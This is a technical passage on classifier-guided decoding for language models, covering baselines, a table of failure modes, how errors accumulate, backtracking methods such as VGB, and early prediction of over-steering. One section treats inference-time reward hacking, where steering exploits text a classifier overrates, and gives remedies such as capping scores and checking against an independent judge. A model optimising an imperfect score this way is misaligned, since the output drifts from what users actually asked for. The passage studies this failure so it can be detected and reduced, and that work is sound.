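Plain prompting is the most important baseline. Four versions of the system separate the effect of prompting from that of the classifier: the base model alone, with an instruction, with the classifier, and with both. A fifth version, with the classifier's scores shuffled among the candidates, shows whether the scores matter. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) included a similar control in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model,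 write test cases for a Python function, and used small classifiers to decide when to erase and rewrite text.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out prefixes | Distinct correct test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 96% | 71.4% ± 1.1 |
| 2 layers | 97% | 68.7% ± 3.5 |
| 4 layers | 97% | 69.9% ± 3.8 |
| 8 layers | 97% | 68.4% ± 1.5 |
| Random scores | 50% | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
| No classifier | – | 66.0% ± 4.2 |

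Classifiers that were almost always right on held-out prefixes improved the output by only 2 to 5 points over random scores, and even the best result was less than two standard errors better than random.

Detecting small effects also takes many prompts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 53 per cent, a test needs about 2,200 independent comparisons, several times more than most steering experiments have used.

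### Diagnosing failures

Poor steered text can have several causes that call for different remedies.

| Failure | Sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | Results worsen as answers get longer | Drift test; compare results by length | Backtracking, or a loss that penalises drift |
| Unfamiliar text | Good predictions on ordinary answers, poor ones on steered answers | Let the base model finish steered prefixes | Train on those completions; steer less |
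| Exploited score | The classifier's score rises while an independent judge's falls | Score a range of strengths with both | Cap the score; relabel the exploited answers |
| Scores near 1 for every candidate | Token probabilities hardly change | Sample endings after several candidates | Harder training examples, or longer blocks |
| Conflicting preferences | One preference improves as another gets worse | Count unsteered answers that meet both | Separate strengths, or a joint label |

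*Unfamiliar text* appears because steering pushes the base model towards answers it would rarely write, so the classifier has seen few of them. To check for this, the program stops steered answers partway and lets the base model finish them without steering. The endings must be unsteered because the classifier predicts how the base model's answer would turn out without steering. Labelling a steered prefix by how its steered answer ended would make the prediction look too pessimistic. The same completions can also go into the training data, much as *Q♯* trains on prefixes from its own steered solutions.

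*Exploitation* happens when steering finds text that the classifier overrates. If playful training answers contained many exclamation marks, strong steering may produce exclamation marks without jokes. Random noise in the scores, which Einbinder and colleagues tested, is a milder problem because it doesn't favour the same text every time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score harder must eventually make the output worse, and offers a procedure for finding the best setting. A simpler procedure is to raise the steering strength until an independent judge's ratings peak.

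Capping the score limits how much steering can exploit it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and $B$, the KL divergence from the base model is at most proportional to $B$ times the steering strength. In their experiments, a cap reduced exploitation. They also show that the best capped score is in effect a yes/no label, which gives $B$ to every answer above a threshold set for each prompt and 0 to every answer below it. A smoothed version of this score won or tied an average of 66 per cent of comparisons with other methods, with GPT-4 as judge. Because ties count, two equally good methods would both score above 50 per cent.

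The power rule depends on ratios between class probabilities, which have no limit when one probability is close to zero. Because a class probability can't exceed 1, raising every prediction below 0.01 to 0.01 keeps the ratio between any two candidates at 100 or less when the strength is 1.

*Scores near 1 for every candidate* can be correct. If three tokens lead to a safe answer with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, steering has almost nothing to improve. The scores are a problem when sampled endings differ in ways the scores don't reflect. The classifier may have identified the class from the prompt, or its training data may have included no answers that began playfully and turned dull. Rescaling the logits to lower the classifier's confidence won't help if it has learned nothing about the difference between the tokens.

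*Conflicting preferences* may come from the request itself. If one in five unsteered answers is concise and one in five is detailed, multiplying the probabilities predicts that one in 25 is both. If only one in a thousand actually is, that estimate is 40 times too high, and stronger steering tends to produce text that is neither concise nor detailed. If some sampled answers combine the two well, a classifier trained on a single label for having both qualities can help find more of them. Otherwise the user has to decide which preference matters more.

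### How small errors accumulate

With an exact classifier at a strength of 1, the scores at successive tokens cancel. With a learned classifier $\hat h$, steering gives a complete answer $y$ the probability

$$P(y)\,\frac{\hat h(y)}{\hat h(\text{empty prefix})}\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat h(y_{<t})}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\,\hat h(y_{<t}, v).$$

The part before the product is the base model's probability, adjusted by the classifier's score for the finished answer. Each factor in the product divides the current prediction by the weighted average of the next predictions, the same two values compared in the drift test. If they always match, every factor is 1 and the product leaves the probability unchanged.

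Suppose that along one kind of answer the current prediction is always 1 per cent above that average. After 500 tokens, the distortion is

$$1.01^{500} \approx 145,$$

so steering makes these answers 145 times too likely relative to answers without the error. This is the worst case, in which every error points the same way. If errors of 1 per cent were independently positive or negative, the typical distortion would be a factor of only about 1.25. Learned errors probably fall somewhere in between, since a classifier that overrates a turn of phrase will do so each time it appears.

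*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every steered answer is valid but the answers occur with the wrong probabilities. A model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is valid if it contains no *c*. The classifier is exact, except that it overrates any prefix ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10 per cent, steering writes *a* 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. In 500 letters, that adds 12 *a*'s, about one standard deviation. In 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, so the steered answers barely overlap with a correct sample.

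In their second example, the classifier's score arrives one token late, so every candidate for the next token gets the same score and steering has no effect, even though each score is within a factor of two of the true value. The late score shows whether the previous token was a good choice, but a program that never deletes tokens can't use that information.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, lets the program delete its latest token. At each step it chooses among these moves:

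- adding a token, with a weight equal to the token's base-model probability times the classifier's score after it;
- deleting the last token, with a weight equal to the classifier's score for the current prefix.

In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C, the weights for adding a token are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02, which total 0.57. If the classifier also gives the current prefix 0.57, the program deletes a token half the time. If the classifier gives the prefix 0.80 instead, the program deletes a token 58 per cent of the time, because the available next tokens are worse than that score implies.

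Over a long run, the weights make the program move from a prefix to its one-token extension as often as it moves back. As a result, it visits each finished answer in proportion to the answer's base-model probability times its final score. Errors in the scores of unfinished answers affect how long this takes, but not the proportions.

The guarantee holds only if the true score of every finished answer is available and the prediction for every prefix is within a fixed factor of the true value. The number of steps in a run then grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. A run may stop at an unfinished answer, and with the necessary repeats the total grows with the cube of the length, though a known modification reduces this to the square. For a 500-token answer, the square is 250,000, whereas ordinary steering takes 500 steps.

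Learned classifiers are rarely accurate on every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a much weaker result for errors that are small on average, without the true final scores. The number of steps grows with the fifth power of the length. For 500 tokens, the bound still allows a typical good answer to be 240,000 times less likely than it should be, though ordinary steering can do exponentially worse.

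In experiments with trained classifiers, VGB matched the correct distribution of a/b/c strings more closely than ordinary steering, and its advantage grew with length. On Python test cases from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70, a difference of about two standard errors, but did not clearly change the variety of the tests. It also produced more coherent 32-token sentences without the letter "e", according to GPT-4o-mini. Most of these improvements required more computation. The program stopped at the first finished answer it reached, which is faster than the method in the proof but can bias the results.

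Botta and colleagues use a simpler rule. When a classifier rejects the text, the program erases a fixed number of tokens, replaces them with the base model's most likely choices, and continues. It can do this only a few times per answer. They first tested whether erasing and rewriting helped without a classifier, at points where a small model trained on strings of brackets was known to make mistakes.

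| Tokens erased | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly completed strings | 33% | 37% | 44% | 59% | 79% |

Erasing one token barely helped, which suggests that the problem began well before the visible mistake. But the strings were only 32 brackets long and the prompts filled at least the first 25, so erasing eight tokens always removed part of the prompt. The prompts were deliberately unusual and had helped to cause the mistakes, but a system answering a user's question can't erase part of the question.

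Accuracy on the same difficult prefixes reached 92 per cent when a trained classifier chose when to step back, with up to four steps of six tokens. On 10,000 new prompts of the unusual kind, up to four steps back of four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179, or from 462 to 200 when the model sampled from its full distribution. These gains are useful but smaller than those at known error points.

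For ordinary answers of a few hundred tokens, Botta and colleagues' limited backtracking is much more practical than VGB. Both methods need a short buffer so that the user doesn't see words disappear.

### Predicting failure from the first tokens

Testing many steering strengths on complete answers is slow. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of steering from the beginning of an answer. They steered by adding a vector to the base model's hidden states, so their predictor doesn't apply directly to steering with a prefix classifier.

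One study generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 targets such as using emojis or writing like a caring peer. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered (the target was missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently). Between 11 and 23 per cent of answers were successful, depending on the model and method. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, and the best range of strengths varied widely between targets.

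To make a prediction, the program writes up to six tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the model without it. A set of decision trees compares the hidden states from the two runs. For the more predictable of the two steering methods, the average F1 score over the three outcomes was about 0.8 for familiar targets and 0.72 for new ones. The trees identified 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered answers but often misclassified successes as under-steering. More than 75 per cent of the information they used came from the first two tokens.

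The predictor then ranked the 45 strengths for each prompt, and the program wrote complete answers only for the highest-ranked ones. Trying up to 20 strengths found a successful answer about 98 per cent as often as trying all 45, and used about 11 per cent as many tokens.

A similar predictor for classifier-guided decoding could use the KL divergence from the base model over the first few tokens and the change in the classifier's score. Over-steering would probably be easier to detect than under-steering, because large departures from the base model show up immediately. Under-steering may be harder to predict for a preference such as concision, where the choice that matters most can come much later.
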